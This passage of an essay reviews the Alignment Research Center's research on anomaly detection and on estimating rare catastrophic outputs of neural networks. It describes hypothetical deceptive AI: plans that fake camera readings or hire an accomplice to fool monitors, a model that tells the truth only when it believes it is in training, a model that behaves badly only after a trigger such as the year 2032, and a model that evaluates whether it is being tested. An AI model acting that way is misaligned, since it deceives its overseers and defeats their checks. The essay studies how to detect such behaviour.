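This is closer to the original problem than anomaly detection is, because an estimate of T's output is itself an answer. It also looks possible in principle, since U solved the same problems as T in training and should therefore contain the information needed to predict T's answer. U might stop computing the right answer once it is no longer going to output it. An estimator then couldn't predict T's output, but it should at least lose its basis for predicting that T and U agree. As Matolcsi understood it,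 ARC had to solve this case before it could solve anomaly detection in general.

Matolcsi never understood how to make use of T. The vague idea was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T. In his counterexample, U is a very good chess network and T is exhaustive search, which tries every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The two often choose the same move, but U has nothing that corresponds to the branches of T's enormous tree. He could not imagine how anyone would explain their agreement by matching parts, or use such an explanation to notice when U plays badly on purpose.

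We can explain why two methods agree without matching their parts, as in the game of Nim. Players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Exhaustive search finds the winner by trying every possible sequence of moves. A much faster method writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. The two methods share no steps, but they always agree because every move from an all-even position makes some column odd, and from any other position some move makes all the columns even. Knowing this, someone could read the column counts inside a fast Nim program and notice if it deliberately named the wrong winner.

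Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and even a strong network's judgement is only approximately right. Explaining why it usually agrees with T would require deriving facts such as the value of a queen. ARC used to accept such facts as empirical regularities, which an explanation records without deriving. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that an explanation of a chess AI should give a lower estimate of its chance of winning when the AI isn't trying to win, because any explanation of its wins has to include how trying to win contributes to them.

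Christiano's comment, though not a response to Matolcsi, suggests a possible reply, which is to estimate the chance of winning instead of T's exact move. This could catch a model that throws games, though it might miss a single poor move that hardly changes the odds. It would also require an explanation that nobody yet has for any chess network.

Chess is an extreme case, since nobody can run T on a full board even once. But Matolcsi is almost as pessimistic about realistic cases. If U answers in a single pass and T reasons at length, their steps may not correspond either. If both can search the web or consult people, the reasons they agree include facts about what is on the web. Christiano has since proposed learning such facts from data (for example, that a calculator gives correct results) and deducing only what the models do with them. Matolcsi thinks a trusted model clarifies what counts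 as an anomaly but does little to help find one.

### Half a deception looks wrong

For the general problem, where there is no trusted model, ARC proposed exploiting the fact that faked readings can disagree when part of the AI's plan is removed. Suppose the AI lets a thief in and feeds an old recording to each of two cameras. If we delete one of the recordings from the plan, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. An honest plan might be to lock the door and sound an alarm. If we delete the lock, the thief may succeed, but the two cameras still agree.

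The test therefore uses the predictor to work out what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and rejects the plan if any part leads to contradictory pictures. Unlike the simpler detectors, this test should accept the nanobot defence, since half a swarm would either save the diamond or lose it on camera. But Matolcsi raises cases in which the test goes wrong, and the last rows of the table show two of them.

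| Plan | Worst result when part is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Let a thief in and feed each camera a recording | Cameras disagree | Reject |
| Lock the door and sound an alarm | Both show an empty vault | Accept |
| Let a thief in and hire someone to fake both cameras | Both show an empty vault | Accept, wrongly |
| Lock the door and guard each camera against a robber who wants to fake its picture | Cameras disagree | Reject, wrongly |

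A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ partial plans, which is too many to check one by one. Matolcsi is not very worried, because an efficient search could probably find the ones that reveal the deception. In the first row, deleting actions at random would be enough. The cameras disagree when the thief and exactly one recording stay in the plan, which happens a quarter of the time if each action has an even chance of deletion. Twenty attempts would miss the deception about three times in a thousand. However, an AI searching for plans that pass the test will tend to find ones in which the fakery is harder to split up.

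Hiring an accomplice is one way to do that. Hiring someone is a single action that the AI either takes or doesn't, so the cameras always agree. ARC considered a similar problem in 2022, when it discussed detecting deliberate tampering. It argued that an accomplice who has to tamper deliberately still leaves something to detect, and that a method that works without accomplices might extend to them. It also suggested watching closely for attempts to delegate. These are reasons not to abandon the approach too early, but they don't provide a test that catches the accomplice.

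The last row has the opposite problem. If we delete the lock and the guard on one camera, the robber steals the diamond and fakes one picture, while the other camera shows the empty vault. The test therefore rejects an honest plan. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

### Deleting parts of the explanation

Matolcsi also doubted that the proposal had much to do with explanations. If the AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and check what the predictor would output from the rest. If the plans were in a form people couldn't read, researchers could delete pieces more crudely, or add random noise to the AI's activations and look for signs of deception. He thought such experiments were promising but didn't require an explanation of the loss. The proposal seemed to him like a later addition to the programme, though he acknowledged that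 he might have misunderstood it.

An earlier version, in ARC's 2022 post, does depend on explanations. It uses a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On D their readings agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. An explanation could include how tampering affects the camera and how it affects the plate, but omit that tampering makes the two change together. It would still account for D, where the diamond produces the agreement.

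For a new input, the detector looks for a version of the explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement. If someone has faked both readings, it finds one that accounts for each reading but not for why they match, and it raises an alarm. If the AI has found a new defence, no such version exists, because accounting for either reading requires including the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, and that fact also explains the agreement. The detector can therefore tell a new defence from tampering, even if D contained no robberies.

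Omitting the connection treats the two acts of tampering as if one could have happened without the other, much as deleting an action does. In principle this also deals with the accomplice, if the explanation describes separately how he fakes each reading. It may not if the explanation includes only the fact that people generally do what they are paid to do. The honest guard may also pass, since both readings still depend on the diamond. But Matolcsi never understood how deletion would work in a full explanation. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he did not know whether the predicted pictures would still be coherent if that fact were deleted.

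In 2022, ARC thought the method was plausible for the simple explanations it was then studying, which track averages and correlations through a computation. It set the method aside until it had a better account of explanations in general. It also suggested a small test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In training, one moving pattern called a glider passes two sensors 200 steps apart. The detector must then flag cases where two separate gliders trigger the sensors with the same timing.

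### Where this leaves the problem

By June 2026, ARC had mostly paused its work on anomaly detection, including its use for eliciting latent knowledge. In an overview for ARC that month, Winer wrote that anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) if anyone could get it to work. He also thinks that distinguishing between making the world good and making the user think it is good is a real technical problem. It falls under the question of what to align an AI to, which he considers the most neglected part of the programme.

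Christiano still believes explanations will help developers train models on the causes of what people observe. But in *Returning to ARC* he says ARC hasn't developed the idea much recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle. He would define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations and concedes that his reasons for thinking this should work are "far from a complete story".

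In the meantime, Christiano suggests asking about things that people could observe. An estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over, but people could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when the model makes its attempt. If the model could fool the investigators too, people could ask about a more drastic investigation, in which they shut down every AI at the most damning moment and investigate. Christiano thinks that being able to answer such questions would provide most of what is needed for safety, and that it would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. This approach would still miss a takeover that even the drastic investigation couldn't detect, and to catch one, people would have to ask about the diamond itself.

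## Estimating rare failures from an explanation

Low probability estimation could succeed even if anomaly detection never does. It starts from the catastrophe detector, C, which returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. For a model M, the quantity to estimate is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Sampling can estimate the probability of a catastrophe only if catastrophes are common enough to turn up in the sample. If 10,000 runs produce none, the probability could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. A system that answers a billion requests would cause about 10,000 catastrophes in the first case and most likely none in the second.

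In his 2025 post for ARC, Neyman suggests building C from a team of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. A model smarter than its investigators could fool them, and then even a perfect estimate of how often C returns 1 would understate how often the model fails. Neyman treats that as a separate problem.

Developers could treat the estimate as the actual risk when deciding whether to release a model, or they could train the model to lower the estimate. Matolcsi finds the second use more promising, but he worries that training against an unreliable estimate would lower it without making the model safer.

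### Three conditions at once

Neyman's example shows how an explanation could help. Suppose we can tell from C's internals that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and from the structure of M and D that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability one in a million, all three hold with probability (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. Estimating each condition's probability separately would take about a million runs per condition, or 3 million in all.

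Three million runs would give only a rough estimate, because each condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in its million runs. With 100 million runs per condition, each estimate would typically be within 10% of the truth and the product within about 17%. That is still a tiny fraction of the runs that direct sampling would need.

This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second condition instead holds in one in a thousand cases where the first does, and the third in one in a thousand cases where both of the others do, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. If the three conditions always occur together, the probability is 10⁻⁶, and if any two never occur together, it is zero.

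We can't determine by sampling which of these is true. If the second condition holds in a thousandth of the cases where the first does, the correlation between them is about 0.001, and both hold once in a billion runs. A sample of 100 million runs would probably contain no such case. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network, and if the explanation is wrong about that structure, no practical test will reveal the error.

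### From the loss to the catastrophe

Although the catastrophe probability is an expected value like the loss, an explanation can be excellent for one and useless for the other.

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3, and G's estimate is off by only 0.001. Suppose also that one output in a billion is catastrophic and that the loss on those outputs is 10 higher than usual. These outputs raise the average loss by 0.00000001, which is 100,000 times smaller than G's error. G could have omitted them, or overestimated their frequency by a factor of tens of thousands, and its estimate of the loss would look just as good.

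One could try to fix this by adding a penalty for catastrophes to the loss. If each catastrophe added a billion, a probability of one in a billion would raise the average loss by 1, and an estimate of the new loss to within 0.01 would give the probability to within 1%. But nobody could check that estimate by sampling, and one of the main reasons to use the loss was that it is easy to check.

ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that deduction can do as well as sampling, isn't enough either. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle permits an error of about ε√p. For p = 10⁻¹⁸ and ε = 0.01, that error is 10⁻¹¹, ten million times the probability, so G could meet the bound by answering zero. ARC needs G to do much better than sampling on events this rare, as G does in the example of the three conditions.

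So getting from the loss to the probability of catastrophe requires an explanation π that lets G estimate that probability with an error small compared with the probability itself. The explanation must also cover C, because Neyman applies the principle to the combined program that runs M and then C. If C is a team of large language models, π has to explain how they work as well as why M predicts text well.

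### The first experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran ARC's first experiments on the problem. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model choosing one particular token as its next output. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and Python code ending in a colon. Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token was drawn at random, independently of the others.

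They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to estimate the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these appeared only about four times in the 4 billion runs, so their estimated probabilities are uncertain by about half. Each method was then limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce useful estimates.

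Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for that search. If the token appears once in a million ordinary inputs but once in a hundred inputs from a chosen distribution, each appearance found this way counts as about a ten-thousandth of an appearance. At each position, ITGIS favors tokens that raise the rare token's score more on average. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

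Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the method closest to ARC's idea of an explanation. It records the model's activations just before the output and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This is the same trick used for the three conditions, and it relies on the same presumption of independence. If both parts contribute equally to the outcome, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10,000 runs to detect instead of 100 million. A simpler baseline, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

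Squared error is a poor way to grade such estimates. If the truth is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the estimate is a thousand times too high, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used a score that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average scores, with the best constant guess standing in for ordinary sampling.

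| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (recombined activations) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (search by position) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (search over whole inputs) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD did better than sampling but worse than both kinds of search. Its lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew, while MHIS's lead rose from 0.94 to 1.15. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than either search method's. Wu and Hilton concluded that QLD's independence assumption was poor. Matolcsi likes the paper but calls it a negative result for ARC's methods.

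Wu and Hilton remained interested in QLD and similar methods because searching for an input that produces the rare output can fail completely. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, since one can treat the outputs as random.

### A second look at the same benchmark

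Search also fails on ordinary models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same three models and objected to the fitted curve because it uses true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. They also replaced the score with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the curve, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. QLD never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

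The new method also works on activations. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps the ones that come closest to producing the token, copies them with small random changes, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive every time, the estimate after thirty rounds is about one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate rather than underestimate.

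Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore depends partly on how one scores the estimates. That strengthens the case for methods based on activations, but it only weakly supports ARC's approach, because QLD and the newer method both fit a distribution to activations recorded while running the model instead of deducing it from the weights.

### Propagating distributions through a random network

ARC's researchers can make that deduction for some untrained networks. In 2025, Neyman reported deductive methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does the same for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function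 to every unit.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of activations in one layer and uses the weights to calculate the distribution in the next, without running the network on any input. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation s equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After negative values are replaced with zero, the unit's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The correlation between two units also follows from their weights.

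From the second layer on, the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the description needs more numbers, called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm keeps the cumulants up to some order K, drops most of the rest, and reads off the average at the output.

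Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a sufficiently high required accuracy, their best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used the function just described. In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

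They also tested cumulant propagation on rare events by replacing the last function with one that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, much like a simple catastrophe detector. With compute equivalent to about 5,700 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, and was more accurate than the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million. In these networks, step 5 works much as ARC hopes, because the description of the activations that gives the average output also gives the probability of a rare one when only the last function is changed.

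### The estimation challenge

Depth is the method's main weakness, and ARC made it the subject of its White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed compute budget. They could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible one to use no sampling.

Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One contestant's best purely analytic method had about 17 times the squared error of their main method, which relied on sampling. Little is public about what the leaders did. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, cites a contestant who reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that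 scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error is proportional to the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which matches the four-layer networks on which the method had beaten sampling. AIcrowd still expected the depth to be a challenge. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due on 15 November.

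ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so the results of one round don't refute it. But those results show that sampling is hard to beat on deep networks even when the weights are random and there is no trained structure to explain.

### Why training makes it harder

In a wide random network, different units are almost uncorrelated and the higher-order cumulants are small, so dropping them causes little error. But training selects weights for their effect on the loss, which can produce the kinds of dependence that the method ignores.

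Suppose three quantities are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as for three coin tosses. An estimate based only on these would put the probability that all three are −1 at 1/8, but this never happens, because the product of two −1s is +1. A method that also tracked third-order cumulants would detect this dependence, but training could produce similar dependences that involve many more units at once.

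This is why Neyman did not expect cumulant propagation to work on a two-layer network even if only the second layer had been trained. In such a network, the largest cumulants might be of a high order. ARC was developing a different method for this case, in which π supplies the information about the trained layer, but had only partly solved the problem.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. Cumulant propagation might handle the random part, but they leave the idea to future work. In a small experiment, they used their estimate of the loss to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They think this may be because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. Their method also needs inputs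 whose distribution has a known formula, such as a Gaussian, and the distribution of ordinary text doesn't have one.

### Long outputs

The failures people worry about usually involve long texts or series of actions, whereas these experiments tested single tokens and single numbers. Matolcsi gives an example of what a useful method would have to handle. Someone sends ChatGPT ten random words from an English dictionary, and the method must estimate the probability that it writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because a response could drift into a story with that ending in so many unlikely ways.

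*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn, so one can calculate exactly how likely the phrase is after any given opening. The difficulty is that the average over openings may depend almost entirely on a few strange ones. Suppose one response in a million turns into a story that has a 1% chance of ending with the phrase, and that in all other responses the chance is 10⁻²⁰. The true probability is about 10⁻⁸, but a sample of 10,000 openings would usually contain no such story and would give an estimate of 10⁻²⁰.

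Newer sampling methods try to steer towards such openings. The ideal guide would be the probability, at each point in the text, that the event will still occur. But before the first token, this is the number being estimated, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. Its method therefore guides the search with a separate signal that needn't be an accurate probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished texts are likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts more of the sampling to those. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks, for both small models and large modern ones.

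These results suggest that estimating the probability of rare events in long texts is not always impossible. But these methods still sample from the model, so they don't show that an explanation could provide the estimate. They also depend on a signal that points towards the failure before it happens.

Matolcsi adds that if ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

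### Knowing as much as the model does

ARC replies that, to avoid a catastrophe, its probability estimates only need to be as accurate as the model's own, not accurate in an absolute sense.

Matolcsi illustrates this with an AI that behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together about once in 125 billion prompts. But because of how people write prompts, unkind ones may well be untrue more often than others, which would make the true rate much higher. ARC holds that if the model has learned this correlation, the weights represent it somewhere and the explanation should include it, and that if the model hasn't learned it, ARC doesn't need to know it either.

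Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but he thinks it leaves little hope of predicting accidental failures, because a model usually contains no information about how often its odd behaviour will be triggered. Three properties that coincide once in billions of prompts have almost no effect on the average loss, so training does little to teach the model their correlation. An explanation that includes only the facts about the data needed to predict the loss could leave out that correlation too.

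The standard suits a scheming model better. A model that waits for a signal before turning on its overseers presumably has some expectation of how likely the signal is, and people would be much safer if they could extract that expectation. But Matolcsi found the standard as unclear here as when ARC applied it to explanations. His colleagues sometimes talked about what the training process "knows" instead, but that didn't make the idea clearer to him.

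If the standard refers to the probability that the model uses in its planning, Matolcsi sees little difference between extracting that probability and extracting any other belief the model might hide, such as the colour of a ball. Both are cases of eliciting latent knowledge. The information would be in the model's computation on the one occasion when it makes its plan, and he doesn't see how propagating probabilities through a distribution of inputs would help find it.

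## Applying the explanation to a different distribution of inputs

Step 6 of the argument is that an explanation built on the training distribution D can predict what the network will do on a different distribution D′, such as the inputs it receives in use. Wu and Hilton study tiny failure probabilities partly because such a shift can make those probabilities much larger.

### Replacing the description of the inputs

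A mechanistic estimate combines a description of the inputs with facts about what the network does to them. The proposal is to keep the facts about the network, replace the description of D with one of D′, and repeat the calculation. For example, cumulant propagation starts from the means and covariances of the inputs, so one can substitute those of D′ and propagate them through the same weights.

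The ten-parameter network from AlgZoo shows how this can work for a trained network. It makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside the line x₁ = x₀, which contain about 1 in 13,000 pairs of independent Gaussian numbers. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.99 on D′, they are usually close together, so more pairs fall near the line. For a correlation ρ, the share of pairs in the wedges grows by a factor of about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which here is about 14. We can therefore predict an error rate of about 1 in 900 without running the network on any correlated pairs.

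That explanation covers every possible input, which few explanations will. A simpler case shows what can go missing. Suppose a unit fires when its input x exceeds 4, and x has a standard Gaussian distribution on D. The unit fires with a probability of about 0.00003. If the mean of x is 2 on D′ and the spread stays the same, the probability is about 0.023, some 700 times higher. Here are three explanations of the rate on D:

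| Explanation | Rate on D | Predicted rate on D′ |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires when x is above 4 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| The unit fires when x is below −4 | 0.00003 | 0.000000001 |
| The unit almost never fires | 0.00003 | None |

All three explanations fit the training average. "Almost never fires" gives no way to calculate the rate on the new inputs, and assuming that the old rate still holds gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 700. The explanation with −4 is as detailed as the correct one, but its prediction is too low by a factor of more than 20 million.

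G can reject the −4 explanation because it has the weights, which for a single unit include the threshold. In a large network, the condition for a behaviour may depend on millions of weights, and π has to supply it. ARC's requirement that one π should answer many questions helps, because if some training contexts push x towards 4, a π that contains only the overall rate will lead to wrong answers in those contexts. But these contexts still come from training, so the requirement does little to make π include conditions that matter only in contexts absent from training.

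The shift also makes the explanation easier to test. The unit would most likely not fire on any of 10,000 inputs sampled from D, but it should fire on about 23 of 1,000 inputs sampled from D′. Researchers could check a transferred prediction by counting how often the unit fires, as long as they can generate inputs from D′.

### A model that behaves differently after training

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's argument that explanations are valuable for safety depends on applying them to a different distribution of inputs. He gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

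As before, t(x) is 1 if the model decides to tell the truth, as it always does on D, and 0 if it decides to lie. The rate of lying on D′ is the share of inputs for which t is 0. To calculate it, G needs information about which signs in the input the model uses to decide, and how often they appear on D′. Fixing t at 1 helps an anomaly detector catch a lie, but here it would make G predict that the model is always honest, even if it lies on D′.

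*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

Hilton's model behaves well until 2032, so testing would reveal its bad behavior only if testers could make its inputs look like they came from 2032. They could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably detect that other details don't fit.

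Hilton suggests filling in the details that testers can't predict, such as who will be president in 2032, at random and hoping that some of the resulting articles convince the model. Suppose three details matter and a random choice gets each one right once in a thousand tries. Then one article in a billion sets off the bad behaviour, which is too rare to find by sampling. Hilton hopes that an estimator could instead find three neurons that each check one detail, and detect that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire, without identifying what makes any of them fire. Developers could then select against models with this structure.

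The estimate of one in a billion only has to be noticeably higher than it would be for a model with no such trigger. It doesn't have to match the probability of failure in the real 2032, which would be close to 1 because every newspaper would be convincing. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a noticeable difference is feasible because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. A deceptive model takes them on purpose, so its rate should be much higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny.

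The testers still have to think of a suitable distribution. When audience members raised this, Hilton answered that ordinary adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, also depends on imagining plausible situations. His method requires less of testers, because they only need a distribution that includes the trigger and don't have to identify the trigger itself.

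### Distributions known only from examples

The calculation for the unit with a threshold used a formula for D′. There are many examples of the messages people send to a chatbot, but nobody has a formula for their distribution.

Winer's overview for ARC proposes assuming a general form for the distribution and using the examples to fill in the rest. In the simplest case, the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. One estimates the mean from the samples, then calculates the network's average output over that Gaussian. The expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is when one runs the network on every sample and averages the results, but it is smaller for any given number of samples.

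For the unit that fires above 4, counting how often it fires on 10,000 inputs from D gives a typical error of about 180% of the true rate. Estimating the mean from the same inputs and then calculating the rate gives an error of about 4%. Counting would need nearly 1,800 times as many inputs to be as accurate.

This advantage depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If one input in 20,000 comes from an unusual source and is far above 4, the true rate is more than double the calculated one, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such input.

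Text has no simple form like this, and much of what a language model learns is particular facts. Matolcsi's example is that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The reason lies in American history, not in the network, so π can only record the pattern as an empirical regularity. Matolcsi thought the programme was most likely to fail on empirical regularities.

For π to transfer, it has to separate these facts from what the network does with them. Suppose a network gives "Obama" a probability of 0.99 after "Barack" and gives one other word the remaining 0.01. If the two words follow "Barack" in the same proportions in the text, the average loss there is about 0.06. If they are equally common, it is about 2.3. G can deduce the network's probabilities from the weights, but it needs data to get the word frequencies. An explanation that recorded only that the network does well after "Barack" would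 not predict the higher loss.

Rare combinations of properties are a harder case. In Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, G might deduce from the network that the three properties together cause a catastrophe. But how often they coincide depends on who writes the prompts, and may be quite different for angry complaints than for homework questions.

Tools add more facts that are not in the weights. An AI that runs Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. The interpreter is a program, so in principle G could deduce what it does. Hilton said ARC's methods need to be flexible enough to handle this, and agreed that it sounds "scarily ambitious". If the AI uses the web, the facts about what is there have to come from data, because no program determines them.

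An agent also influences its own inputs, since its searches and messages determine which pages and replies it reads. If developers change the model, they therefore change the distribution too. For an agent, a description of D′ has to cover how the world would respond to whatever the agent might do, not just list common inputs.

One way to get a formal description is to put a trained generator of realistic inputs in front of the model. But π then has to explain the generator too, and the generator's weights contain the same empirical regularities because it learned from real data. If ARC can build explanations during training with little compute, explaining the generator as well might not add much. The generator would still be unreliable on combinations that were very rare in its training data.

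### Learning about the world and deducing what the network does

ARC's answer is to measure how often different inputs occur but still try to deduce what the network does with them. Winer accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. He considers it safe to measure this because nobody has optimised the world to look good to us. Training has optimised the weights in that way, so ARC doesn't want to rely on measurement for the network.

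This raises the question of which facts π may take from data. If π could include "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as an observed fact, it would hide what it is supposed to reveal.

Christiano's solution is to prefer simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and the network stores it in a tiny share of its weights. Good behaviour by a model M is much harder to express as a fact about the inputs. The hypothesis would have to be something like "inputs are drawn at random, and redrawn whenever M would misbehave on them". That hypothesis contains a complete description of M, so a method that prefers simple hypotheses would never choose it. Christiano hopes the method would instead find a very large number of small facts from which G could deduce the model's performance. He grants that some data have no simpler description, such as the values of a randomly chosen function.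 But a model needs a lot of internal machinery for planning and inference before it can be misaligned, and he expects that what this machinery does can be deduced.

For a model that predicts text written by other people, this division seems sound, because the text would be the same if the model did not exist. It is less clear for an agent. The system that guards the diamond sees only the pictures that follow its own actions. "The cameras show a diamond whatever anyone does" is a very simple hypothesis that doesn't mention the system, and it fits 99% of D. But it presents as a fact about the vault something that is true only because the system is competent. Data from early in training, when the system's defences still failed, would contradict it, as would data on actions that the system would not normally choose. The preference for simple facts would not put the division in the right place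 without those data.

The claim that nobody has optimised the world to look good also has exceptions. Winer mentions data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples for a model to learn from. Text written by other AI systems, including earlier versions of the same model, may be another exception, since training shaped those systems to please people too.

All the samples also come from the past. Nobody can collect newspaper articles from 2032, so a description of that year's inputs has to extrapolate. Christiano accepts this in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*. He wants to separate learning hypotheses about the data, which do need to generalise well, from mechanistically analysing models that behave well under those hypotheses. The approach therefore still relies on something learned from examples being right about new situations. This is an improvement if the main danger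 is a scheming model, because a set of hypotheses about the world has no plans of its own, but it doesn't help much if the danger is that the world changes in a way the hypotheses miss.

ARC has hardly worked on this part. Winer says that until recently the researchers didn't know how to approach it, but that it is now a set of limited technical questions they haven't got round to. Christiano thinks it can wait until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, because if the programme fails, it will probably fail there first.

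### Training against the estimate

Developers might not need an accurate description of D′. They could instead let an adversary search for distributions on which G estimates a high probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. ARC's post on tail risk describes this for Gaussian inputs. The adversary chooses the mean and covariance that maximise the estimate, and the developers adjust the weights to reduce it. In general, with C as the catastrophe detector and M_θ as the model with weights θ, they look for

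min over θ of max over D′ of G(E[C(M_θ(x))] | π), with x drawn from D′.

For the unit that fires above 4, suppose the adversary may move the mean of x by at most 2. It moves the mean to 2, and the estimate rises to 0.023. If training then raises the threshold to 6, the estimate falls to 0.00003, and the rate on D falls to about one in a billion. The adversary needs a limit because moving the mean to 10 would make failure almost certain, but only on inputs that may never occur. Training against those inputs could destroy useful behaviour without any benefit.

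This method can improve a model before anyone has seen it fail. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.1 cuts the failure rate on D by about a third. A sample of 10,000 inputs would usually contain no failures before or after the change, so it would give ordinary training no signal. An estimate calculated from the threshold would still reflect the improvement.

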